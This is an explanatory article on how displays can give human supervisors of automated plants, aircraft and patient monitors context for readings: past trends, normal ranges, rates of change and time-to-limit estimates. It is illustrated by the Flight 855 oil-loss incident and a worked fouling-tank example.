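# Putting data in context for human supervisors of automated systems: past baselines, forecasts and expected-versus-actual displays

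## What a supervisor must judge from a reading

People who supervise automated plants, aircraft and vehicles work mainly from readings. A reading is the current measured value of one variable, such as a temperature, an oil pressure or the level in a tank. A supervisor can answer few questions from a reading alone. A tank at 60%, for example, may have been at that level all month or may be filling toward an overflow. Display designers therefore add context by plotting a variable's past values, marking how fast it is changing, forecasting its next values, or showing it beside the expected value calculated by a model and the variables it depends on. Most research on these techniques comes from process control, nuclear power and aviation.

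### Eastern Air Lines Flight 855

On 5 May 1983 a Lockheed L-1011 left Miami for Nassau with 172 people aboard and leaked oil from all three engines. Trujillo (1994), in *Effects of Historical and Predictive Information on Ability of Transport Pilot*, a NASA study of cockpit dials, reports that the crew shut down engine 2 after a low-oil alert, and that the oil quantity in engines 1 and 3 then fell visibly for 15 to 20 minutes before their alerts came. If the crew had noticed the fall earlier, they might have saved those engines for the landing.

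The crew probably had less time than that. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984) puts the gap between the alerts at about eight minutes. When the aircraft levelled off, shortly after 0908, all three gauges showed about 18 quarts out of 21. At 0915 the low-pressure light for engine 2 came on, and the flight engineer found 8 quarts there and about 15 in each of the other two. By 0923 all three gauges read zero. Trujillo's lower figure of 15 minutes fits only if the count starts at levelling-off, before anyone had reason to suspect a leak.

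The reading of 15 quarts did not worry the flight engineer. He expected the gauges to vary by up to 3 quarts either side of 18, so 15 was just within the range he expected. He had also not looked at the oil gauges for about five minutes because he was preparing the landing data, and after 0915 the shutdown checklist took up another four. The NTSB criticised both gaps. It added that because the gauge could be off by 3 quarts, he should have considered that the true quantity might be as low as 12. Another clue was that the gauges for all three engines had fallen since levelling-off.

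But projecting those readings forward would not have saved the engines. At a loss of 3 quarts every seven minutes, the oil would have lasted another 35 minutes, but the gauges reached zero in eight. Either the leak sped up after 0915, perhaps because the crew had chosen climb power for the return to Miami, or the gauges had been reading high.

When the oil gauges for all three engines read zero, the crew did not believe them. The captain put the odds of all three engines running out of oil together at "one in millions I would think". The crew were still looking for an electrical fault that could upset all the gauges at once when engine 3 stopped at 0928. Engine 1 stopped five minutes later. The aircraft glided from about 13,000 feet to about 4,000 before the crew restarted engine 2 and landed at Miami with nobody hurt. The captain's odds would have been sensible for three unrelated leaks,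 but these leaks had a common cause. Mechanics had fitted magnetic chip detectors (probes that catch metal particles in the oil) to all three engines without their O-ring seals. Eastern had recorded 12 incidents with these detectors and seals in the previous 20 months, some involving engine shutdowns, but the crew knew of none of the shutdowns. The NTSB called the crew's reasoning logical and thought most pilots would have reasoned the same way.

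### Supervisory control and situation awareness

The flight engineer's task that morning was one part of supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, defines this as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run under automatic control. Usually a computer reads the sensors, works out a correction and moves the valves or control surfaces. The person sets the starting conditions and goals, watches, and adjusts now and then.

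Because nobody can watch everything, the system also has alarm limits, values at which it alerts the operator. On the L-1011, the minimum oil pressure for normal running was 30 psi, and a light warned of low pressure. But oil pressure gives a late warning of a leak. At 0915, the pressure in engines 1 and 3 was still in the green band although both engines were losing oil.

Human factors researchers call what the supervisor needs situation awareness, and most follow Mica Endsley in dividing it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. The crew of Flight 855 had trouble at every level. For some minutes nobody looked at the gauges. Once someone did, 15 quarts looked like ordinary fluctuation, and later the three zeros looked like an electrical fault. The crew never had a useful estimate of how long the engines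 would run. In *A Survey and Comparison of Human Monitoring of Complex Networks*, Su and Yurcik (2005) reviewed research on water supply, power grids, air traffic control and nuclear plants, and in all four found the same need to relate the present state to possible future ones.

A single number supports the first level and hardly touches the other two. To get further the supervisor has to make four judgements: is this normal, which way is it going, how fast, and does it fit the other readings? With a plain dial, all of that happens in the head. Trujillo, who went on to test dials with past and predicted values on 18 airline pilots, lists the steps. The pilot must work out how quickly the pointer is moving, whether it is speeding up or slowing down, and how far it has to go to the alert threshold. From these come the decisions that matter, namely whether there is a problem, how urgent it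 is and how much time is left. If the rate is steady, the last of these is a division:

time to alarm = (alarm limit − reading) ÷ rate of change

If the rate is not steady the answer is wrong, as it would have been on Flight 855.

The fourth judgement is harder in a process plant, where variables affect one another. *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs* describes operators who must follow several coupled variables and their rates of change at once just to identify the plant's state. They must also develop a feel for when to act.

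### A tank with a fouling outlet

In this example, a 50 m³ tank is 60% full, so it contains 30 m³ of liquid. Liquid flows in at a steady 10 m³ an hour. An automatic controller holds the level steady by adjusting an outlet valve, and a high-level alarm sounds at 80%. At the start, the valve is half open and liquid flows out as fast as it flows in.

Now the outlet slowly fouls. Each time the outflow drops, the level begins to rise and the controller opens the valve a little further. If flow is proportional to the valve opening and the small rise in pressure from a fuller tank is negligible, a clean outlet with the valve wide open would pass 20 m³ an hour.

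| State of the outlet | Flow possible with valve wide open | Valve opening | Actual outflow | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20 m³/h | 50% | 10 m³/h | 60%, flat |
| Partly fouled | 13.3 m³/h | 75% | 10 m³/h | 60%, flat |
| Half its capacity gone | 10 m³/h | 100% | 10 m³/h | 60%, flat |
| Fouled further | 8 m³/h | 100% | 8 m³/h | climbing 4 points an hour |

The level stays constant through the first three rows, although the outlet has lost half its capacity by then, so an operator who watches only the level sees no sign of the problem. In the fourth row the controller has no valve travel left. The tank gains 2 m³ an hour, or 4 percentage points, and the level reaches the alarm, 20 points higher, in five hours. When the alarm sounds, the tank has room for another 10 m³, which takes five more hours to fill at the same rate, or less if the fouling continues.

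*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), an early and much-cited paper on what automation leaves for people to do, describes this mechanism in general terms. Automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting the change in the variable, so no trend appears until the process is beyond control. Sudden breakdowns are easier to spot. Bainbridge concluded that the automation should also monitor for unusual movement of variables, which in the tank example means movement of the valve.

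Just before the level starts to climb, a supervisor would be right to judge that it is normal, that it is not trending up or down, and that its rate of change is zero. Only the fourth judgement, comparison with another reading, reveals the fault, because the valve is wide open to pass a flow that used to need it half open. Flight 855 had a similar pattern, with oil pressure corresponding to the level and oil quantity to the valve, though no controller was masking the fault there.

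### Alarm-driven and proactive monitoring

An operator who waits for the alarm learns of the fouled outlet five hours after the level starts to rise, and much longer after the fouling began. *Proactive Supervisory Decision Support from Trend-Based Monitoring of Autonomous and Automated Systems* (Smallman and Cook, 2013) analyses waiting for alarms and an alternative to it. Smallman and Cook interviewed process control specialists at an oil refinery and a chemical plant in Texas, and 27 specialists in military unmanned systems. They found essentially the same monitoring loop in both fields.

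Current practice, as they described it, centers on alarms. Operators diagnose a problem only after it becomes apparent, under time pressure and often while more alarms arrive. Most alarms compare one value with one threshold, regardless of what else is happening, and in a crisis many go off in quick succession.

In proactive monitoring, by contrast, the supervisor looks for developing deviations before they reach an alarm limit. The supervisor first plans which indicators to follow and which hypothesis to test against them, such as "the process is stable". When something departs from normal, the supervisor predicts whether it will become a problem and compensates early. The only drawback Smallman and Cook list is that the supervisor must pick the right indicators, but it is a serious one. Someone who diligently follows the level of the fouling tank will do no better than the alarm until the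 valve is fully open.

Smallman and Cook compared how people work with how they should work according to specialists, earlier research and military doctrine, but did not test one method against the other. They also had an interest in promoting their own remedy, small trend icons called Trendicons, for which they were seeking a patent, and their sponsors included a maker of control systems. The contrast they draw may still be right, but experiments are needed to measure the size of the advantage. Most people work somewhere between the two extremes. Su and Yurcik found proactive work most clearly among air traffic controllers, whose job is to predict where aircraft will be.

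### How operators supply the missing context

The operator of a well-automated plant will probably spend long, quiet shifts waiting for something to happen, which Bainbridge took to be the central difficulty. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person can keep watching a source for only about half an hour if little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

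For *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* (2000), Mumaw, Roth, Vicente and colleagues observed control room operators at two nuclear plants during normal running. The hard part of the work was finding and pursuing the changes that mattered against a noisy background, rather than picking out a faint abnormal sign against a still one. Su and Yurcik, summarising the same study, explain that the background was noisy because some component or instrument was always broken, missing or under repair. The alarms didn't take this into account, so work on a component could set off the same alarm as its failure.

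The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Attention to a single steady gauge may well fade within half an hour, but a whole control room gives operators plenty to watch, much of it meaningless. In *Finishing the Interface Design*, a talk on the research, Roth concluded that monitoring in normal operation is closer to problem-solving than to a vigilance task. The title refers to how the operators dealt with this. They reduced meaningless changes on their panels, made important information stand out, and got information from the equipment that its designers had not planned for it to give. They also set up their own indicators and alarms and left themselves reminders.

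Newer equipment did not remove the need. Vicente, Roth and Mumaw (2001), in *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?*, watched 11 operators for about 88 hours in a computer-based control room and found that they used many of the same strategies as operators with older equipment, mostly through different actions. An earlier paper on the fieldwork, *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, reports that computer-based rooms required operators to know more about the interface. Both papers describe what experienced operators do, but they do not measure how many faults the homemade methods catch.

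Smallman and Cook collected further workarounds, nearly all of which restore some missing context. Drawing on earlier research, they report that nuclear operators printed out control screens and wrote down observed values to rebuild the history that the display did not keep. Military drone operators told them in interviews that they circled key parameters on their screens and noted starting values to compare with later ones. In process plants, experts laid miniature trend graphs (plots of a variable's recent values against time) over the piping diagrams used as their main displays, or built separate screens full of such graphs. This helped only partly, because the diagrams became more cluttered and there were more screens to relate to one another.

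A starting value written on a screen is about the simplest context a reading can have. If "60%" were written beside the tank, an operator who saw 68% would know the level had risen, and if the time were written too, that the rise had taken two hours. The note would not help during the long stretch when only the valve was moving, unless someone had also written down the valve's starting position, "50% open".

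## Showing past values and normal ranges

A trend graph shows a variable's recent history instead of only a handwritten starting value. The control system stores readings at a fixed interval, and the display draws them as a line with the newest at the right-hand edge. A designer can draw a normal range behind the line, which is the band in which the variable stayed during past normal operation. Whoever sets up the graph has to choose its time window, vertical scale and other settings, and a poor choice can hide an important change.

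### Building a trend graph

The time window usually matters most. Suppose deposits took three weeks to close half of the fouling tank's outlet, and a loose lump then cut the maximum outflow to 8 m³ an hour. Two hours later, the level has risen from 60% to 68%. On a graph 200 pixels high that covers 0 to 100%, each percentage point takes up two pixels.

| Time window | Line for the level | Line for the valve opening |
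|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Rises 0.7 points, about one pixel, so it looks flat | Flat at 100% |
| 8 hours | Flat for six hours, then a clear bend and a rise of 16 pixels | Within about a point of 100% throughout, so it looks flat |
| 4 weeks | Flat, with a narrow tick at the right-hand edge | Climbs from 50% to 100% over three weeks |

An operator with only the 10-minute graph would see nothing wrong with a tank three hours from its alarm. The 8-hour graph shows the rise, but the fouling that causes it is visible only over weeks. Longer windows make short events harder to see, though. On an 8-hour graph 600 pixels wide, a three-minute surge is less than four pixels across, and on the 4-week graph it is too narrow to see.

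A graph can miss changes shorter than its sampling interval. With one reading an hour, a five-minute surge has about a one in twelve chance of appearing. Regular cycles can also create a false trend. If the level swings up and down every 62 minutes and is recorded every 60, the stored points form a slow wave 31 hours long, which an operator could take for a real drift. Hourly averages reduce that problem but also shrink the surge, since a 12-point rise lasting five minutes adds only one point to the hour's average. A patient in *You Can't Be With Your Patients All the Time* (2026), an interview study of a wearable monitor, had a similar worry about sparse readings, that a blood pressure taken every four hours might be high only because the patient had just been to the toilet.

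On the 10-minute graph, a vertical scale from 67% to 69% would turn the invisible rise into a line that climbs a third of the way up the screen, but it would magnify a harmless fluctuation of the same size just as much. If the display rescales itself to fit the data, the same slope can represent a different rate of change each time. *Back to the Future*, a trade article on control screens from Control Global, objects that operators can never get used to a pattern on trend displays whose scaling keeps changing. The slope matters because a trend graph gives the rate of change only implicitly, as *Comparing Rate-of-Change Cues in Trend Displays for a Process Control System* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2011) points out.

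In simulation studies with anaesthetists from two hospitals, participants took longer to notice a change when the graph's vertical axis was shorter and when the display showed more variables. A designer who wants to show five or six variables at once can overlay all the lines in one tall graph or give each variable its own small graph. *Effectiveness of Animation in Trend Visualization* (Robertson, Fisher and colleagues, 2008) proposed both layouts as alternatives to animation. Overlaid lines make timing easy to compare, but a level in per cent and a flow in m³ an hour share no scale, so the point where they cross means nothing. Separate graphs keep the lines from crossing, but each graph is shorter. Expert operators in the oil and chemical industries, who use trend graphs for proactive monitoring, are also split between two preferred layouts, which suggests that their industries have no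 settled guidelines.

A plain line seems a safe choice for plotting the data. Schutz compared three formats in 1961 for a task with complex decisions and recommended line graphs, with vertical bars a close second. Missing data and irrelevant points worsened people's performance.

Smoothing removes some of the irrelevant variation. A simple moving average replaces each reading with the mean of the last few. The exponentially weighted moving average gives recent readings more weight and needs only one stored number:

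z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)z_{t−1}

Here x_t is the new reading, z_{t−1} is the previous smoothed value, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.1, the newest reading contributes 10% of the smoothed value, the one before it 9%, the one before that 8.1%, and so on. If the noise in successive readings is independent, smoothing multiplies its standard deviation by √(λ/(2 − λ)), which is 0.23 when λ = 0.1.

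Smoothing also delays the display. When a variable rises steadily, the smoothed line eventually lags by (1 − λ)/λ readings, which is nine minutes at one reading a minute. For the tank, this lag causes a negligible error of 0.6 points. On Flight 855, a line smoothed this way would still have shown about 10 quarts when the gauges for engines 1 and 3 reached zero.

### Computing a normal range

The commonest method takes readings from a period of normal running and computes their mean and their standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a reading from the mean). The band is then:

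normal range = mean ± k × standard deviation

*Industrial process monitoring in the big data/industry 4.0 era*, a review, traces the field back to Walter Shewhart's work in the early 1920s. Shewhart's control charts mark the normal range as the mean plus or minus k standard deviations, where k is usually 3. Bao's thesis on process safety uses this rule to separate abnormal from normal operation, with a moving average to filter out noise.

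Suppose the tank's level averaged 60% over a normal month, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The band then runs from 58.5% to 61.5%. If the level starts to climb at 4 points an hour, it leaves the band in about 22 minutes but takes five hours to reach the alarm at 80%. Smoothing can give an earlier warning because smoothed values vary less, which allows a narrower band. With λ = 0.1 and independent noise, the band narrows to 60% ± 0.34 points, and the smoothed level leaves it after about 12 minutes, even though it lags behind the actual level.

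A band for the valve would help far more. If its opening normally varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the band runs from 44% to 56%. The opening passed 56% when the outlet had lost about 11% of its capacity. If the fouling was steady, this happened on the fifth day, more than two weeks before the level moved.

A smaller k narrows the band, which gives earlier warnings but more false ones. When readings follow a bell curve, about one in 370 falls more than three standard deviations from the mean, and about one in 22 falls more than two. At one reading a minute, k = 3 puts a normal reading outside the band about every six hours for each variable. A plant with 200 variables would average one every two minutes, though in practice they cluster because successive readings tend to be similar. Operators can tolerate this if the band is only a shaded background, but not if every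 crossing triggers an alarm.

Many variables do not follow a bell curve. The flow through a relief valve, for example, is zero most of the time and cannot fall lower. For such variables, a designer can use percentiles of past readings, such as the 1st and the 99th, as the edges of the band. Percentiles require no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but these two leave 2% of normal readings outside the band. More extreme percentiles need a lot of data. Among 1,000 readings from a bell curve, only one or two lie beyond the upper three-standard-deviation limit, so an equally extreme percentile would depend on just those readings.

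A plant with more than one operating mode needs a separate normal range for each. Suppose the tank spends half its time at 60% for production and half at 30% for cleaning. The pooled readings have a mean of 45% and a standard deviation of about 15 points, so the band runs from 0 to 90%. The level would pass the alarm limit before it left the "normal" range. Separate bands for each mode, 3 points wide, solve this as long as the system can identify the current mode.

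Goodstein, Pedersen and colleagues (1974), in *The Operator's Diagnosis Task under Abnormal Operating Conditions in Industrial Process Plant*, saw the same weakness in alarm systems. Most compared variables with their values at full load, which made them ineffective during start-up. They proposed changing the limits automatically as start-up proceeds. When conditions vary continuously, a few fixed modes are not enough, and a model has to calculate the normal value.

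A designer can also let the baseline move by centring the band on an exponentially weighted average with a very small λ. This suits a variable that drifts with the seasons, but the baseline can also follow a slow fault, such as the fouling, and keep it inside the band.

### A frozen normal profile

Goodstein and colleagues wanted operators to be able to screen a whole plant at once and catch trouble before any alarm, including situations the alarm designer never foresaw. One of their examples was a survey display for a power plant boiler. The system "freezes" the plant's normal profile (the values of its variables in normal running), and the display shows how far each variable has moved from its frozen value. When the plant is running normally, the display shows a row of marks at zero.

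Variables in different units need a common yardstick, and the standard deviation can provide one:

shift = (reading − frozen value) ÷ standard deviation

When the tank's outlet is partly fouled, the level stays at 60%, so its shift is zero. The valve is 75% open instead of 50%, so its shift is 25 ÷ 2, or 12.5. The valve's mark is far out of line with the others, so nobody has to remember the valve's usual position.

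Goodstein and colleagues also suggested showing deviations as differences in brightness, so that an operator could take in many variables at a glance. They suggested that the computer could store the past behaviour of every signal and derive an "experience-based" normal range from it, with tolerances for differences in how individual operators run the plant. They offered all of this as speculation, to be followed by laboratory and simulator tests.

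A display on a commercial anaesthesia machine later used a similar principle. Six vital signs formed the corners of a hexagon, which was regular when every value was ideal and distorted when one deviated. *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* (Andrade, Quinlan and colleagues, 2020), a review of 16 studies, reports that 13 anaesthesia residents detected changes faster and more accurately with this hexagon, or with a set of sliding scales, than with numbers alone. But the manufacturer dropped the hexagon from its next machine because very few customers used it.

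The review mentions a possible reason, which also applies to frozen profiles. To make the normal shape regular, the designer has to stretch or compress each variable's scale, so a serious change in one variable can look smaller than a serious change in another. Dividing by the standard deviation does not solve this problem. A variable that hardly ever moves will move far off the line for a trivial reason, while one that normally swings widely can come close to a dangerous value with only a modest shift on the display.

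### Noticing that something has changed

Experiments on past values seem to contradict each other, and much of the conflict comes from differences in their tasks. Trend graphs do best when people only have to notice a change. The anaesthetists from the two hospitals noticed changes sooner with a graph of past values than with a numeric display, and were equally accurate with both. But when the numeric display contained as many past values as the graph, the difference in speed disappeared. Most of the benefit seems to have come from having the past values rather than from seeing them on a graph.

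In *Detecting changes in dynamic functions with tables and graphs*, participants watched for changes in the size of regular waves and detected more of them with line graphs than with tables. The difference was large when the waves could either grow or shrink, but much smaller when they could only grow, probably because people who know which change to expect can scan a table for it. A plant operator seldom knows which way the next fault will push a variable, so the large difference is more relevant.

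The experiment closest to supervisory control used a simulated power plant, in which operators had to detect and handle both local and system-wide faults. They responded significantly faster when the display showed past trends, whether or not it also showed predictions.

By contrast, G. P. J. Spenkelink's *Aiding the Operator's Anticipatory Behaviour* (1990) found that historical information made people worse at detecting an oncoming abnormality in a changing situation, according to Trujillo, who does not report the size of the effect. People may have been studying the past values when they should have been watching the current one. The finding is a reason for caution about adding history to every reading by default, but it is weak evidence for leaving it out.

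### Predicting from past values

To estimate the time left before an alarm, the operator has to extend the line into the future, which people do less well. Arnold Van Heusden (1980) asked people to estimate the next point of a series from a static display. According to Trujillo, when the display contained fewer past points, people forgot the information in the points they could no longer see, then overestimated how fast the series was moving and underestimated its acceleration. Trujillo cites this as evidence that people have difficulty using history, but it could equally support showing more of it.

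Trujillo's own history dial was an ordinary round dial with only a small T-shaped mark at the value from five seconds earlier. Each of the 18 pilots watched a moving needle for 5 or 10 seconds and then estimated when it would reach an alert range 50 units away. The true answer was between 20 and 80 seconds. The average error was about 21 seconds with the history mark and 18 with the plain dial, but the pilots felt slightly more confident with the mark and thought it took less effort.

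Most of them described the same calculation. They estimated the gap between the mark and the needle, worked out how many such gaps would fit into the remaining distance, and multiplied by five seconds. A small error in judging the gap changes the result a lot. If a needle moves steadily and is 80 seconds from the alert, the gap is only about 3 units. A pilot who judges it to be one unit wider, about one degree of arc, gets 60 seconds instead of 80. With the plain dial, most pilots could not say how they reached their estimates, and Trujillo suggests they were judging the movement directly.

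The choice of dial explained less than 1% of the variation in error size, while the way the needle moved explained about 17%. Average errors were 13 seconds when the needle moved steadily and 26 seconds when it sped up and then slowed down. The experiment is therefore evidence against showing a single past value near the current one, but it did not test a trend graph, which would have let the pilots see the curve.

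People are not good at extending curves, even when they see a full graph. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* tested series that grow by a constant factor. Earlier work had suggested that people estimate growth from the first few differences between neighbouring points. Dividing the same curve into more points makes those differences smaller, so the growth looks slower than it is. An operator reading a finely sampled record of a runaway reaction could make the same mistake.

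People also read patterns into noise. Theocharis (2018) used real series whose points were independent and had no trend, so the best forecast was the mean. People's forecasts were too close to the last point, and in all three experiments this bias was stronger with a continuous line than with separate dots. In *Graphs versus tables*, people forecast the next two points of 20-point series. Graphs gave somewhat larger errors than tables when the series had no trend, but tables gave larger errors when there was one, because people using them underestimated it much more. The graphs' advantage with trends matters more for a supervisor looking for a developing fault, and a normal range behind the line may reduce some of the error when there is no trend.

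According to *Adaptive anchoring model*, people who saw a series one value at a time relied more on recent values than people who saw it all at once. They predicted the next value better, but were no better at estimating the average. An operator who has watched a graph all shift may therefore read it differently from a colleague who has just arrived. Neither should have to estimate the normal level by eye when the system can compute it.

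How much history a display should show also depends on how far ahead the operator has to look. In Yamashita's (1986) experiment, reported in *Analysis of human prediction of discrete time series*, 14 people tended to predict the next point from the points just before it. For points further ahead, they used the series' cycle if it had one. The display for a tank that fills every morning and empties every night needs to show more than a day of history.

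### Deciding what to do: trials in hospitals

Most controlled trials of trend displays concern patients. The most demanding, reported in *A randomized, controlled trial of computerized physiologic trend monitoring* (Cunningham, Deere and colleagues, 1998), was a randomised trial that ran from 1991 to 1993 in a newborn intensive care unit with 12 cots. For the first seven days of life, each baby had a trend display all the time, on alternate days or not at all. The display made no significant difference to any outcome, including time on a ventilator, deaths and development at one to four years of age. Staff accepted the system and said it had improved their understanding of newborn physiology. If so, they may have applied what they learned to the babies without a display, which would have made any benefit look smaller. A display can also affect a patient's outcome only indirectly, through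 many decisions and treatments.

Other studies looked at the decisions staff made. In a 2005 experiment by Law and colleagues, 40 newborn-unit doctors and nurses chose more of the right actions after reading a written summary of a patient's data than after looking at trend graphs. In *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words*, van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues (2008) repeated the comparison with 35 staff and 24 recorded cases, each about 45 minutes long. Participants chose from 18 actions, and their score was the share of appropriate actions they picked minus the share of inappropriate ones, with a maximum of 1. Scores averaged 0.33 with trend graphs, 0.39 with summaries by experienced clinicians, and 0.34 with summaries by a computer program. Participants scored significantly higher with the clinicians' summaries than with the graphs, and the format did not affect how long they took.

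The clinicians' summaries differed from the graphs in content as well as format. The graphs contained artefacts, such as a line that drops to zero when a probe falls off, which the clinicians had left out. They had also grouped related measurements into a coherent account. The program tried to remove artefacts too, but its texts did no better than the graphs, so filtering alone may not explain the result. The clinicians' summaries probably helped because their writers had already done part of the interpretation for the reader.

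Two experiments by Görges and colleagues, which Andrade and colleagues describe, had better results for trends. Intensive care staff had to decide which of two patients needed attention first. The new displays showed 12 hours of past values for five variables, with the target zone highlighted. Both the 16 nurses and the 15 physicians decided faster and more accurately with the new displays than with conventional equipment. But the new displays also showed the state of the drug pumps on the same screen, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the trends alone. More than half the nurses still preferred the conventional display, but only one physician did.

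Tappan and colleagues made a smaller change, adding a triangle beside each number on an otherwise unchanged patient monitor. The triangle grew with the computed probability that the variable had changed. With the triangles, twenty-two anaesthetists detected changes 14 seconds sooner on average and missed 11.2% of them, compared with 18.8% without. This design relies on software to detect changes, so the result depends on how well the software does that.

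Recent studies confirm that past values contain useful information but provide less evidence on how to display them. *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2* (2025) reviews changes to a score that hospitals calculate from vital signs to identify patients who are getting worse. Adding past values improved the score's predictions in three studies. One modified score included the patient's highest score from the previous 24 hours, which made predictions of death within a day moderately more accurate. *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* (2026), a trial on two surgical wards, concerns how often staff receive readings rather than how earlier readings are displayed. In the 2026 interviews about the wearable monitor, nurses described using trends to discuss care with colleagues, although staff mainly valued the system for detecting deterioration and deciding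 whom to see first.

The hospital findings about perception probably apply to control rooms too, since a short axis or a crowded graph is just as hard to read there. Artefacts are probably a shared problem as well, because operators at nuclear plants also work with instruments that are broken or under repair. The baselines are less transferable. A newborn admitted an hour ago has no record of normal health, so staff have to judge the readings against values from other babies, whereas a plant that has run for years can supply a normal range for each of its tanks in each operating mode.

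## Showing how fast a value is changing

The control system can calculate a variable's rate of change from stored readings and show it as a number, an arrow or part of an icon, so the operator doesn't have to judge it from the slope of a trend graph. The system can also use the rate to calculate how long the variable will take to reach its alarm limit. However, noise affects a calculated rate much more than it affects the readings themselves.

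### Estimating a rate from noisy readings

The simplest estimate uses two readings:

rate = (latest reading − earlier reading) ÷ time between them

Suppose the tank's level is rising at 4 points an hour. The system takes one reading a minute, and each reading has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. In one minute the level rises by 0.07 points, but the noise in the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of 0.7 points. A rate calculated from consecutive readings would typically be wrong by 42 points an hour, ten times the true rate. If the readings are 10 minutes apart, the typical error falls to about 4 points an hour.

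This method ignores every reading between the two. A least-squares slope uses them all, by fitting the straight line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the readings as small as possible:

slope = Σ(t_i − t̄)(x_i − x̄) ÷ Σ(t_i − t̄)²

Here t_i is the time of each reading, x_i is its value, and t̄ and x̄ are the averages. The slope's standard error, which is the typical size of the error caused by noise, is the standard deviation of the noise divided by √(Σ(t_i − t̄)²). A 10-minute window contains 11 readings and the sum is 110, so the standard error is 0.5 ÷ √110, or 0.048 points a minute, which is 2.9 points an hour. Over 30 minutes, the sum is 2,480 and the standard error falls to 0.6 points an hour.

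| Window | Standard error from the two end readings | Standard error of least-squares slope | Range of 95% of slopes when the true rate is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4.2 points/h | 2.9 points/h | −1.6 to 9.6 |
| 30 minutes | 1.4 points/h | 0.6 points/h | 2.8 to 5.2 |
| 60 minutes | 0.7 points/h | 0.2 points/h | 3.6 to 4.4 |

With the 10-minute window, about one slope in 12 would show a falling level. The longer windows avoid this but take longer to show the full rate. Fifteen minutes after the level starts to rise, half the readings in the 30-minute window are from before the rise, and the slope averages 2 points an hour. It takes another 15 minutes for the slope to reach 4 points an hour.

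A short window doesn't always reveal a change sooner, though, so a system can calculate the slope over both a short and a long window. Ten minutes into the rise, the 10-minute slope averages 4 points an hour, which is 1.4 times its standard error. The 30-minute slope averages only 1.1, but that is 1.8 times its much smaller standard error. The long window therefore gives stronger evidence of a rise but a worse estimate of its speed. For a much faster change, the short window gives both stronger evidence and a better estimate. If the level started to climb at 40 points an hour, after three minutes the 10-minute slope would be 3.3 standard errors from zero and the 30-minute slope 2.3.

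A filtered derivative needs no window. It takes the rate between each pair of neighbouring readings and smooths it with the same kind of weighted average that a designer might use on a trend graph:

r_t = λ(x_t − x_{t−1}) ÷ Δt + (1 − λ)r_{t−1}

Here r_t is the new estimate, Δt is the time between readings, and λ is again a number between 0 and 1. The system has to store only the last reading and the last estimate. With λ = 0.1, the typical error is 3.1 points an hour, and the estimate takes 22 minutes to reach 90% of a new rate. Matching the 30-minute slope's error of 0.6 points an hour requires a λ of about 0.02, but the estimate then takes nearly two hours to reach 90%, so the least-squares slope is the better choice for this tank.

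More frequent readings help only if their noise is independent. With a reading every 10 seconds, the standard error of the rate over 10 minutes would fall from 2.9 to 1.3 points an hour. But if the noise comes from a slow wave on the liquid that lasts several minutes, the extra readings mostly repeat one another. The formula would then give a standard error that is too small, and the operator would trust the rate too much.

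### Time to limit

If the rate stays constant, the time to limit is the distance to the alarm limit divided by the rate. At 68%, the tank is 12 points below its alarm, so at 4 points an hour it has three hours left. Noise in the reading has little effect, since half a point changes the answer by less than eight minutes. Error in the rate has a much larger effect. With the 30-minute slope, the calculated time would usually be between 2.3 and 4.3 hours, while with the 10-minute slope it could be anything from 75 minutes to never. The ranges are lopsided because, when dividing by the rate, underestimating it adds more time than overestimating it by the same amount removes.

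The uncertainty shrinks as the level approaches the limit. At 78%, the 30-minute slope gives an estimate of 23 to 43 minutes, which is precise enough to tell an operator to act now. When the tank is steady, the estimate is almost meaningless because the estimated rate fluctuates around zero. A display might show 33 hours, then no estimate, then 50 hours. These jumps would be distracting in a countdown, a format that researchers have also tested on pilots. A designer can hide the time until the rate exceeds twice its standard error, or 1.2 points an hour with the 30-minute slope. This hides little useful information, because a slower rise from 60% would take more than 16 hours to reach the alarm.

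In the fouling tank, the end of the valve's travel is a more useful limit than an alarm. If the outlet loses half its capacity steadily over three weeks, the valve is 60% open after seven days and opening by another 1.7 points a day. Dividing the remaining 40 points by that rate gives 23 days, but the valve will be fully open in 14. After two weeks the calculation gives nine days when seven remain. It always overestimates the time left, dangerously, because each further loss of capacity requires a larger movement of the valve than the last. Even so, an operator who saw "23 days" would know that something was wrong while the level still looked perfect.

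### Numbers, arrows and slope lines

The most direct cue is a number, such as "+4.0 points/h" beside the level. It is precise, but an operator with 50 variables has to read 50 numbers and know what rate is normal for each. An arrow shows the direction at a glance but gives only a rough idea of speed. A slope line is a short line angled to show the rate. Some displays use a small picture of one of seven standard patterns, which distinguish, for example, a steady rise from one that is speeding up or slowing down. An operator who sees that a rise is speeding up knows not to rely on the calculated time until the value reaches its limit.

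In 1974, Goodstein and colleagues sketched ways to draw the rate of change into the reading itself, as a supplement to trend graphs. They wanted to help operators detect changes early and check corrections they had made. Suppose the operator of the tank halves the inflow. The level will stay high for a while, but the operator can tell almost at once from its rate of change whether the correction was large enough, and can judge where the level will end up.

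Yin and colleagues compared two of these cues in a simulated process control task with undergraduates. They modified trend graphs to show the rate of change explicitly, either as a number or as a line shape. Performance improved, especially with the line shape, perhaps because people can compare the angles of several lines without reading any digits. However, the students had no experience of what rates were normal for the process. A professional who knows that a certain temperature never climbs faster than 2 degrees a minute might get more from the number. The researchers regarded the result as a first step toward putting such cues in industrial displays.

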